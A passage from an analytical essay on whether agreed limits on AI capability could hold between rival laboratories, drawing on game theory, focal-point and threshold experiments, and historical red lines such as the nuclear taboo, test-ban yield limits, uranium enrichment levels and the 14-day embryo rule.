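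Schelling described how governments also probe limits while pretending not to. They might fly over a border and call it an accident if anyone objects. If nobody does, they do it again, and the flights become normal. Measurement error would give an AI laboratory a similar excuse. The laboratory could say that a model two points over the limit was within the test's margin of error, and if its rivals accepted this, it could build its next model from that higher score. AI progress comes from many small improvements, which provide plenty of such steps. A comment on the forum post *Smokey, This is not Nam* gives these small improvements as one reason clear red lines are hard to draw.

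Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought that the Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time without realising that American patience was limited. He also suggested that the Korean War may have begun as an attack that its planners hoped was too small to bring in the United States. He wrote that a government that can't make its limits precise may benefit from a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable, because even a small trespass is then risky. This could backfire between AI developers, since a laboratory that overreacted to a measurement error would start the race that everyone wanted to avoid.

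The political scientist Dan Altman has studied how states exploit weak limits. He uses "red line" to mean a line that a state threatens to defend. A fait accompli is a limited gain that a challenger takes without permission, betting that the other side will give way rather than escalate. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) gives the example of a criminal who grabs a man's wallet and bets that the man won't attack him to get it back.

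In his doctoral thesis, Altman (2015) argues that a red line is especially vulnerable to this if it has any of four kinds of grey area. In disputes over territory, the grey areas are islands between two countries' main territories and borders whose position is unclear. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other. Countries also have more disputes where ownership is unclear, so this doesn't prove that unclear lines cause land grabs. But Altman also finds that grey areas make it easier to take land without provoking a war, which gives a challenger a good reason to look for them.

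States cross clear lines too. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918. Only the seizure of the Falklands provoked a war, and in the last century no third country fired a shot to defend the victim. A state either takes an island or it doesn't, so the owners could see what had happened, and they mostly decided that it wasn't worth fighting over. Altman concludes that declaring a clear policy is not a complete solution, and that tripwires are often the best remedy. A tripwire is a small force placed where an attacker can't avoid fighting it, like the Western troops in West Berlin during the Cold War. The troops might not be able to hold the territory, but their governments would find an attack on them much harder to overlook.

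### How a number can hold

The unravelling argument assumes that each side relies on its own measurement, so one solution is to let everyone see the same measurement. Hoffman and colleagues imagine Harvard students with a norm of wearing flip-flops only when the large thermometer overlooking Harvard Square shows 95 degrees or more. The norm can hold even though 95 is just a point on a continuous scale, because the students all read the same display and know that the others do. France and the United States could likewise enforce a limit on civilian deaths if they committed to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations. A single enforcer can also use a numerical threshold, because it doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. The American Environmental Protection Agency sues companies whose emissions push pollution above a threshold. A government could limit its own laboratories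 in the same way, but rival governments have no such agency above them.

Morris and Shin worked out how accurate public information has to be for more than one equilibrium to exist again. In the investment game, if private errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the players need a shared public estimate with a standard deviation below about 0.17. They can then use an obvious choice to settle on one of the equilibria. The public estimate can therefore be less accurate than the private readings and still have this effect. If private errors shrink to 0.01, the public estimate's standard deviation has to be below about 0.05.

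Public news matters so much because each player also learns from it what the others have heard. Morris and Shin cite a study by Michael Chwe, who found that companies pay more per viewer to advertise during the Super Bowl when they sell things that people want partly because others have them. For the same reason, a test result would affect AI rivals more if an evaluator published it than if the evaluator gave it to each of them in confidence.

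Repeated play is another answer, because it changes the payoffs. Suppose that each laboratory either races from the start or follows the rule described earlier, restraining until its rival races, and that each round counts for a fraction *d* as much as the one before. If only one laboratory races from the start, its advantage now lasts only one round. The level at which a laboratory needs exactly 50% confidence rises from 1 to (1 + *d*)/(1 − *d*), which is 2 when *d* is 1/3 and 3 when *d* is 1/2. Laboratories that cared enough about the future could therefore keep restraining up to human level and beyond. But the payoffs would still determine how far, and each laboratory would still have to recognise when the other had raced.

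More elaborate models of repeated play differ on whether repetition leaves room for an obvious line. Yildiz's lecture notes, *Global Games*, describe a model in which a large group of people repeatedly decides whether to attack a regime. This model can have many equilibria, including some with quiet periods between attacks. In another model, conditions drift over time and people can't always change their choices immediately. If they can change them often enough, they all make the risk-dominant choice, just as in a single round.

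A numerical limit could work if both laboratories let an inspector test their systems and announce publicly whether any of them is over it. The inspector's reading is continuous and may be slightly wrong, but the announcement has only two possible values, and the same announcement goes to both laboratories. If each mishears it 5% of the time, they are about as well placed as with the 95% detector. If neither mishears it, each knows what the other heard. An error by the inspector moves the line slightly but doesn't make the laboratories doubt each other.

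An inspector's public announcement also helps when the gain from racing grows with capability. Suppose the limit is human level, at *θ* = 2, and the inspector is never wrong by more than 0.2. When the inspector announces "under", it becomes common knowledge that capability is at most 2.2, so nobody has to worry that the rival's reading is above 3, the level from which the unravelling began. A laboratory at 2.2 will restrain only if it is at least 71% confident that its rival will too, and it can be that confident if both have agreed to follow the announcement. The same inspector could support a line at almost any level up to about 2.8, so an obvious level could again help the laboratories choose one. Above 3 the announcement would make no difference, because racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

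Both sides would have to trust the inspector and give the inspector access to all their systems, including secret ones. Tests would have to be frequent, because a laboratory might pass the limit the day after an announcement. And if the inspector announced that a laboratory was over the limit, somebody would have to respond. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, and an announcement does not prevent that.

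The rivals could also keep the inspector and change the number. David Manheim, in a forum comment on red lines for AI, repeats an old joke about a reservoir with a sign that says "Do Not Drink Below This Line". Whenever the water gets too low, the managers move the sign down five feet and call it "restructuring the baseline". Manheim supports red lines that have force behind them, but thinks drawing new ones without it is at best unhelpful. An inspector can establish whether a system is over 60, but gives nobody a reason to prefer 60 to 61, and could announce breaches just as clearly if the laboratories agreed to raise the limit by a point.

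## Do people settle on an obvious line in experiments?

Schelling's evidence that people settle on the obvious choice included a few dozen answers to informal puzzles. Economists have since tested similar puzzles with more people and real money.

People may make the same choice only because they share a preference. If most people like the number 7, two strangers who each name a number will often both say 7 without thinking about each other. To rule out this explanation, *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared people asked to match a partner with people asked only to pick something. If the matchers agree more often than the pickers, they must be using some idea of what will stand out to someone else. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), a review of later experiments, concludes that people find focal points easily when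 every match pays both players the same.

### Does a difference in kind stand out?

*Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024) tested something close to Schelling's claim about differences in kind. Students at the University of California, San Diego were each given three cards and paid $5 for choosing the same card as an anonymous partner. One set of cards named two little-known American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin. Of the students trying to match, 64% chose Tianjin, compared with 48% of those who just picked a card. Two students trying to match would choose the same card 47% of the time, compared with 33% if they chose at random.

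This advantage disappeared when the cards had famous names on them. When the choices were Abraham Lincoln, George Washington and Shanghai, only 38% chose Shanghai, and the students did no better than chance. Only 22% chose Tianjin when it replaced Shanghai. Most students trying to match didn't pick the odd card, even though it was easy to identify. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid other students to find the odd one out, 92% named Shanghai and 80% named Tianjin.

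Human level may have Tianjin's advantage when the alternatives are test scores nobody has heard of, but it may lose that advantage when they include other well-known proposals, such as stopping immediately.

People in different places may also use different criteria to choose. Gneezy and Rottenstreich describe an earlier experiment in which Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues gave Dutch players a list of Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon, Madrid and Mannheim. Mannheim was the odd one out because it isn't a capital, and 44% chose it. English players had a similar list with Calais as the odd one out, but 61% chose Paris. The lists weren't identical, so nationality may not explain the difference.

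Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing had Americans and Indians choose between two unequal divisions of money and an equal one. Isoni and colleagues report that Indians were more likely than Americans to follow a cue towards an unequal division, while Americans responded more strongly to a cue towards the equal one. This difference matters for an AI limit because the limit has to be obvious in more than one country.

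### When each player prefers a different match

In the card games, neither player cared which card they matched on. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) is the best-known test of what happens when players do care. Two players each chose X or Y and won money only if they chose the same letter. When every match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time.

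The researchers then changed the payoffs so that one player earned more from matching on X and the other earned more from matching on Y. A ten-cent difference cut the share choosing X to 52% and the expected rate of matching to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins. When the favoured player earned $6 or $10 and the other earned $5, the expected rate was 46% or 47%. Players tended to mismatch because most of those facing the ten-cent difference chose the letter that paid their partner more, while most of those facing the larger differences chose the letter that paid themselves more.

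Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, got a more encouraging result from a game that looked like bargaining. Each player had a base on a grid, with two discs between the bases, and secretly claimed one or both discs. If both players claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. In some versions one disc lay closer to each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others the discs' positions gave no such hint. The table shows the share of the available money that the players could expect to earn.

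| Values of the two discs | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% |
| 6 and 5 | 65% | 49% |
| 8 and 3 | 51% | 46% |
| 10 and 1 | 37% | 35% |

The hint still helped when the discs differed a little in value, but made no significant difference when they were worth 10 and 1. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni and Sugden, 2025) reports a more recent experiment of this kind, in which players again claimed near discs more often than far ones. Some players favoured by the hint didn't take the advantage.

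Nearness may work better than the letter X because people can use it to work out who should have what. "Human level" only names one option, as X does, so Crawford and colleagues' result may be more relevant.

Coordination can suffer either because one player ends up with less or because the players prefer different outcomes. To separate these causes, Isoni and colleagues devised a game about a couple choosing between two pizza restaurants. The woman likes pizza more than the man does, so she gains more wherever they meet, but neither cares which restaurant they choose. Players of this game agreed more often than players who wanted different outcomes, even when one earned 17 and the other 4. If this carries over to AI, unequal benefits from a limit would be less of an obstacle to agreement between laboratories than a dispute over which limit to have.

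In one experiment, players who didn't know which disc was worth more to either of them claimed the nearer disc less often than in an equivalent game with no conflict. Rivals may also not know how much each limit is worth to the other, and the experiment found no sign that such ignorance makes people less inclined to fight.

### Talk, practice and larger stakes

Most of these players were students who played each other once, for small sums, and couldn't talk. Laboratories and governments can negotiate for years over much higher stakes, and other experiments give some idea of how much these differences matter.

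A single message can strongly affect which outcome people settle on. Russell Cooper and colleagues studied a game in which one matching outcome gave the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other gave the reverse. According to Isoni and colleagues, pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome 19% of the time, but 96% of the time when that player could first send a non-binding message. Even letting her move first, without showing her choice to the second player, raised the figure from 19% to 62%. In AI, though, both sides can send messages, and a rival could answer one proposed limit with another.

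Open bargaining seems to make obvious cues less important. In another version of the disc game, each player could see and respond to the other's claims for 90 seconds. Players rarely left discs unclaimed, and they made the shares as equal as they could. When the shares couldn't be equal, the positions of the discs influenced who got the larger one. Schelling expected obvious cues to matter more than this in open negotiation. AI developers who negotiate may therefore pay more attention to what they would lose under each limit than to which limit is most obvious.

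Practice with the same options helps people match, though not necessarily on the option that differs in kind. Gneezy and Rottenstreich had students choose among the actors Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver for seven rounds, and showed them everyone's choices after each round. The median rate of matching rose from 37% to 85%, but the share choosing Driver, the only man, fell from 22% to 13%. Students mostly switched to whichever name had been popular at the start. When the options changed every round, matching didn't improve. Repeated dealings might therefore help AI developers settle on a limit, but which limit they settle on could depend on chance early choices.

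Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran games like Crawford and colleagues' with payoffs from a tenth of the usual size to three times it. Higher stakes led players to choose the obvious label more often when every match paid both players equally, but not when they preferred different matches. The largest prizes were still small sums, so this is weak evidence about stakes the size of a company or a war. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng compared teams of two with individuals and found that the teams chose the obvious option more often, especially when payoff differences were small. This is mildly encouraging because groups make the decisions in laboratories and governments.

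### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A limit might also be obvious because disaster lies just beyond it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a common pool. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip in the pool earned each member 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged their own contribution, neither of which was binding.

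When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups reached it. The other two fell short because one student in each contributed far less than promised. Ten of these 20 groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. The remaining 20 groups in the experiment knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. A computerised wheel picked it after they had contributed, and all 20 groups suffered the loss. Rivals in AI might therefore be able to restrain themselves without agreeing on how bad a disaster would be, but they would need a good idea of where it begins.

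In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), the same researchers recruited 300 more students and tried narrower ranges to find the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation breaks down.

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Average group contribution | Students who contributed at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
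| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145 to 155 game had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss, but no group had any chance when the range was only ten chips wider.

The payoffs explain why behaviour changes there. An expensive chip costs a student €1 and returns 5 cents, so its net cost is 95 cents. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range *w* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*w*. Buying it is worthwhile for the student if

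15/*w* ≥ 0.95, which gives *w* ≤ 15.8.

In a wider range, each student does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

The students in the 140 to 160 game did have an obvious target. Contributing 160 chips as a group would have made them safe, and 69% of them proposed exactly that number. Although 64% pledged their equal share of 16, only 33% contributed it. Groups facing a range of 145 to 155 couldn't reach exactly 155 with an equal split, because students couldn't contribute half a chip, but they still contributed 154 on average. In these games, having a reason to keep to the target mattered more than whether it could be split equally.

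The tolerable range grows in proportion to the loss, so the same formula would give a range of 158 chips for a loss of €150. An AI disaster could be far worse than anything in the experiment, which would make restraint worthwhile under much greater uncertainty. But restraint would cost a laboratory far more than a few euros, and racing might win it a lasting lead, which no student could gain by holding back chips. The students also knew the range and the odds within it, whereas nobody knows at which level of capability the danger from AI begins, or even what range to consider.

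Researchers might narrow the range as AI improves. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) simulated this with 240 people from the University of Western Australia's campus, in groups of six. Each player had $40 and decided in each of ten rounds how much to put into a common fund. If the total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had kept. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and two-thirds of those groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed.

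Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that remained uncertain. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference (38%). Narrowing it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61%, but the improvement over 42% wasn't statistically significant with ten groups in each condition. Uncertainty did less harm here than in Magdeburg, possibly because the range started at zero, so every dollar contributed made the loss less likely.

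Even with the narrower range, only two of the ten groups raised enough to remove all risk, which would have taken $22 from each player. Players tended to propose a total of about $120, the middle of the range, which left them a 50% chance of disaster. They may have chosen the midpoint because it was the obvious number to aim for. Rivals could settle on human-level AI as a limit in the same way and find that the danger had started below it.

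### A leader and a follower want different ceilings

Players in the threshold games all began with the same amount of money, but rival laboratories start from different positions. Suppose one already has systems that outperform the best people in a few fields, while the other is a year behind. If a rule against AI beyond human level applied to existing systems, the leader would have to withdraw some of its best ones. If it applied only to new systems, the leader could keep what it has, and the follower would have to stop trying to catch up in those fields. Each side has a reason to read the rule in its own favour. A ceiling well above today's best systems would avoid the dispute, since the leader could keep its systems and the follower could catch up, but it would not restrain anyone for some time.

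Suppose two laboratories prefer different readings of the rule. A shared reading is worth 4 to the laboratory that prefers it and 3 to the other. If they follow different readings, each thinks the other is cheating and they race, which is worth 2 to each. A laboratory should accept its rival's preferred reading only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will insist on it. If nothing marks out either reading, the game has an equilibrium in which each laboratory holds out for its own preference two-thirds of the time. They then end up with the same reading in only four cases out of nine, although both would rather accept either reading than race.

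An early card experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, which Isoni and colleagues also review, gives some idea of how a leader might behave. Two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 only as a set. Each player demanded a share, and they were paid only if the demands totalled £10 or less. When each held two aces, 95% asked for £5. When one held three, the two obvious choices were to split the money equally or in proportion to the aces. Of the players with three aces, 52% asked for £5, 24% for £6 and only 12% for their proportional share of £7.50. Of those with one ace, 48% asked for £5 and 33% for £2.50. The stronger players mostly didn't press their advantage, but they had it by the luck of the deal. A laboratory that had spent years and billions of dollars building its lead might feel more entitled to keep it.

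Promises can help unequal players agree. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues in which groups of six had to raise a set amount of money to avoid disaster. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players in each group contribute the maximum and the other three contribute nothing, and after that the players chose for themselves. Without communication, those who had kept their money went on contributing much less. But when players could make pledges, the richer ones offered to make up the difference, the poorer ones believed them, and groups avoided disaster far more often. A leading laboratory might have to make a similar offer, perhaps by giving up more than its rival. However, Tavoni's players knew exactly how much they had to raise, whereas a leader and a follower in AI don't know how much restraint would be enough.

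## Which lines between rivals have held, and were they differences in kind?

Outside these experiments, governments and scientists have tried for decades to keep to limits, with wars or careers at stake. If Schelling was right, limits that mark a difference in kind should have lasted better than limits set at a number. The table lists six cases, chosen to include both failures and successes.

| Limit | Kind or degree | Who watches it | Position in 2026 |
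|---|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons (since 1945) | Kind | Everyone, since an explosion is hard to hide | Unbroken |
| No bombing of civilians in cities (1939) | Kind on paper, degree in practice | Whoever is under attack | Collapsed in 1940; now a rule of international law that armies often break |
| No nuclear test above 150 kilotons (1974) | Degree | Each side's instruments | Probably kept while the two countries were testing |
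| No nuclear test explosions (1996) | Kind, with a disputed edge | An international network of sensors | Not legally in force, but most countries comply |
| No uranium enriched to 20% or more | Degree | International inspectors | Still the standard dividing line, though Iran has gone to 60% |
| No research on human embryos past 14 days (1979) | Degree, with a visible marker | Regulators and ethics committees | Law in several countries; the main scientific guidelines dropped their ban in 2021 |

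### Nuclear weapons since 1945

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow wrote that, without drastic disarmament, nuclear war within ten years was a mathematical certainty. In *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to think Snow was exaggerating. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the eighty-one years since Nagasaki.

The limit survived an attempt to abolish it. In February 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the United States should "break down this false distinction" between nuclear and other weapons. That autumn President Eisenhower approved a policy paper under which nuclear weapons were as available for use as other munitions. In 1954 American officials told their NATO allies that the weapons had become conventional. In March 1955, during a crisis over Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, Eisenhower said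 he saw no reason not to use them on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet".

Schelling read these statements as attempts to change people's minds, because officials who already thought of the weapons as ordinary would not have needed to keep saying so. He also suggested that a tacit convention can be harder to destroy than a written one, because it exists in people's heads and nobody can tear it up.

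Using nuclear weapons might have done more to break the convention against them than talking about them. When Vietnamese forces besieged the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Radford, discussed using atomic bombs. According to the historian McGeorge Bundy, they hoped partly to make such bombs internationally acceptable. Schelling thought that Quemoy might have seemed an even better opportunity. Small nuclear weapons fired at an invasion fleet would have killed only soldiers, and America's allies might have approved. But China didn't invade. The convention was only about ten years old, and it may have survived because its opponents never got a good chance to break it.

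Later governments protected the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Under Kennedy and Johnson, the United States spent heavily on conventional forces so that NATO could fight in Europe without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union officially denied that a European war could stay non-nuclear, yet it paid for aircraft that could carry conventional bombs, a capability that would have been useless if every such war had to go nuclear. Schelling considered this one of the most important arms agreements of the Cold War, although neither side ever acknowledged making it.

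People defended the line against nuclear use even where crossing it might have done some good. A 1970s proposal would have generated clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling saw experts reject it unanimously without bothering to argue. Critics opposed the neutron bomb, designed to kill people with less damage to buildings, because it would have been tempting to use and would have blurred the boundary between nuclear and conventional weapons.

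### The bombing of cities

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Roosevelt asked the European powers not to bomb civilians. Britain, France and Germany all agreed, on condition that their enemies did the same. German aircraft bombed Warsaw heavily that month, but for the next eight months Britain and Germany mostly avoided bombing each other's cities.

On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam. The next day the British government allowed its air force to attack industrial targets in the Ruhr. On the night of 24 August German crews dropped bombs on central London, probably because they were lost, and Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the following night. Germany began its sustained attack on London two weeks later. By February 1942 Britain's bomber force had orders to make the morale of German civilians its main target.

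For bombers, the line between soldiers and civilians was a matter of degree, though it sounds like a difference in kind. Docks, railway yards and arms factories stood among houses, and crews flying at night often couldn't find the right town. A British study in 1941 found that only about one in three crews who reported bombing their target had come within five miles of it. A government whose people had just died in an air raid couldn't tell whether the enemy had missed a military target or had started aiming at civilians.

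The same governments kept the limit on gas throughout the war. An accident could not have blurred that limit, because a gas bomb that lands on the wrong town is still a gas bomb. But Britain also had a stronger reason to break the limit on bombing. After France fell in June 1940, bombing was almost the only way Britain could attack Germany directly, and it had no comparable need for gas. The contrast fits Schelling's theory but doesn't prove it.

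### A hundred and fifty kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the two governments chose this limit. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. President Nixon proposed 100 when he reached Moscow. Overnight his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, learned that the Pentagon insisted on at least 150, and he raised the offer before the Soviet side had replied. Nobody claimed that anything special happened at 150. Negotiators who can talk to each other don't need an obvious number, provided that both sides can accept the one they reach.

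The treaty's limit was easy to live with. It took effect almost two years after the signing, and in the meantime the United States tested new warheads at roughly two to seven times the limit. Each side assumed that the other had used the delay this way. The treaty also excused one or two slight, accidental breaches a year, under what officials called the "whoops" clause.

Measuring the explosions was harder. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from the strength of the seismic waves that reached stations abroad. They described their estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings would fall between half and double the true yield. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is

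ln 2 / 1.96 ≈ 0.35.

A legal test of 140 kilotons would then have had a 42% chance of reading above 150. To keep the risk of being falsely accused to one in twenty, a government would have had to limit its tests to about 84 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine argue that better methods could have reduced the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3, which would have raised that limit to about 120.

The readings also had a systematic error. The rock under Nevada is hot and absorbs seismic waves, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger at a site on colder rock. American scientists had known this since the 1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that readings of Soviet tests needed a correction too, but it chose one only about half as large as the data suggested because it didn't want to risk underestimating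 the tests.

From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated the violations as fact. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) blamed the accusations on a failure to correct properly for geology. Van der Vink and Paine agree, and report that with the best correction every Soviet test falls within the scatter expected from explosions of 150 kilotons or less. They also think that officials who opposed a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. A 300-kiloton test had less than a one in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and a country that cheated with one ran the same risk of a reading above 600.

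The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates of a bomb's yield with measurements from a cable buried about ten metres away, based on how fast the shock wave crushed it. In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans use this method on an American test. It put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department announced that the test had respected the limit, and the American ambassador said that neither government had a problem with it. The Soviet news agency noted that Soviet seismic instruments, which the Americans had called unreliable, had measured 140. Relations had improved by then, and the two governments no longer had to treat a reading over the limit as a violation.

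According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, these joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. By then the two countries had carried out about 500 tests under a limit that neither had ratified. Both very probably kept to it, but for much of that time one said it didn't believe the other was complying. Similar distrust could cause a limit on AI capability to fail even if nobody cheated.

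### Is zero any clearer?

A complete ban on nuclear tests should avoid arguments about whether an explosion was 140 kilotons or 160. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, forbids nuclear explosions of any size. The United States Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

The treaty doesn't define an explosion. Weapons laboratories use ordinary explosives to compress plutonium, and some of these experiments could release a tiny amount of nuclear energy. The American government interprets "zero" as ruling out any self-sustaining chain reaction, which leaves it free to run experiments that stop short of one. In 2019 the head of the American Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to this standard, and Russia denied it. Seismic sensors can't settle the question, because no network can reliably detect explosions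 below a certain size.

So even a limit of "none" is slightly vague. But the dispute over zero is about experiments too small for distant instruments to detect, while the dispute over 150 kilotons was about explosions far larger than the Hiroshima bomb. The world recognised each of North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017 as nuclear, though this didn't stop North Korea from carrying out the later ones.

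### Uranium at 20%

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb-makers prefer about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency classifies uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched. A bomb made from uranium enriched to much less than that would be impractically large.

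The enrichment process is the same below and above 20%, and the percentages are a misleading measure of how close a country is to a bomb. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235 and no uranium is lost between steps, the standard formula gives the following shares of the work needed to turn natural uranium into 90% material.

| Enrichment reached | Share of the work done |
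|---|---|
| 3.67% | 59% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 60% | 97% |

A country that has enriched uranium to 20% looks less than a quarter of the way to 90%, but it has already done almost nine-tenths of the work. A score on an AI test could mislead in the same way if points take more effort to gain on some parts of the scale than on others.

Iran first enriched uranium to almost 20% in 2010, saying it needed fuel for a research reactor. Two years later Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, held up a drawing of a bomb at the United Nations and drew a red line on it. He wanted to stop Iran before it had enough 20% uranium to make a bomb with a little more enrichment. Iran kept its stock below that amount, partly by turning some of it into reactor fuel. A numerical limit backed by a credible threat may have worked for a while, though Iran could have had other reasons for staying below it.

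Iran accepted a 3.67% ceiling on uranium enrichment in a 2015 agreement, and the United States withdrew in 2018. Iran went slightly above the ceiling in July 2019, returned to 20% in January 2021 and reached 60% that April. It presented these steps as reversible responses to others' actions, such as the American withdrawal and the sabotage of its Natanz plant. Neither 20% nor 60% brought an immediate military response. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, when Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Inspectors could not confirm afterwards where that stock was.

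Iran's steps up to 60% enrichment look like salami tactics. Poor measurement doesn't explain them, because inspectors reported the levels publicly and Iran announced them itself. Other governments knew that Iran had passed 20% but had no agreed response. Iran could also go well beyond 20% and still claim to be on the safe side of another recognised line, 90%, which is widely known as weapons grade.

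### Fourteen days in the life of an embryo

The closest parallel to a limit on AI capability may come from biology, where regulators drew a line across a continuous process before anyone could reach it. In 1979 an American advisory board proposed that scientists not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory beyond 14 days after fertilisation. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990.

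An embryo develops gradually, but at about 14 or 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears. It is the first visible sign of the body's organisation, and after it forms the embryo can no longer split into twins. Chan (2018) explains in *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* that the Warnock Committee also considered pain. The nervous system starts to develop at around 17 days, so the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. It didn't claim that an embryo acquires moral standing on day 14. Chan describes the 14-day limit as a compromise between people who disagreed about what an embryo is.

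Warnock defended the 14-day limit on practical grounds. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Researchers can also see the primitive streak without disturbing the embryo. British law requires scientists to stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first. A limit on a continuous process can therefore have some of the clarity of a difference in kind if a recognisable event happens near the point where people want to stop.

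Keeping to the limit was easy at first. *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021) points out that embryos survived in the laboratory for only five or six days when the committees chose the limit. Scientists could therefore accept it without giving up any research they were able to do, while opponents of embryo research gave up their demand for a complete ban.

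In 2016 two teams, one American and one British, grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and then stopped because of the limit. Some scientists soon called for revising it, arguing that studying later embryos could help explain miscarriages and birth defects. Scientific American has reported that two teams kept monkey embryos alive for 25 days, which made the limit look more like a real constraint.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines scientists in many countries follow, removed research on human embryos past 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It didn't set a new limit, and Scientific American reported that it now suggested considering such proposals case by case. The Hastings Center's *Human Embryo Research Beyond 14 Days* criticised the society for dropping the limit without public discussion and then calling for one. Some of the researchers behind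 the 2016 experiments, who stood to gain from a change, had helped revise the guidelines.

National laws didn't change with the guidelines. The Hastings Center cites a survey in which 17 of 22 leading research countries allowed embryo research, and 12 of those 17 had the 14-day limit. But pressure to extend the limit has continued. In 2025, *Human embryo research*, by De Los Angeles, Benvenisty and colleagues, set out a route to a 28-day limit. One of those colleagues was Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz, who had led the British experiment and had earlier said that the limit should not change without more rigorous debate. Britain's fertility regulator, the HFEA, has also recommended an extension. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics began a review in early 2025 and planned to finish it in autumn 2026. As part of the review, it invited more than 100 members of the public to consider the options (*Citizens’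 Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’*, 2026).

Supporters of a change can't easily agree on a replacement. Matthews and colleagues mention 28 days, the closing of the neural tube (which begins at about 17 days) and case-by-case review. Twenty-eight days is four weeks and twice the current limit, but so far it has no marker as convenient as the primitive streak. *Bright-Line Policy and the Future of the Fourteen-Day Rule*, a 2025 commentary, credits the current limit's success to its clarity, its stability and the public trust it has won.

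Scientists have also found a way round the limit by coaxing stem cells into structures that resemble embryos, without using an egg or sperm. Scientific American's *Scientists Create Human Embryo-Like Structures with Stem Cells* describes models that look like a 14-day embryo. These models are never fertilised, so nobody knows when to start counting the days. Matthews and colleagues add that in less than 14 days a model can imitate events from about day 17 of an embryo's development, without forming a primitive streak. Both tests in British law depend on development following its usual course.

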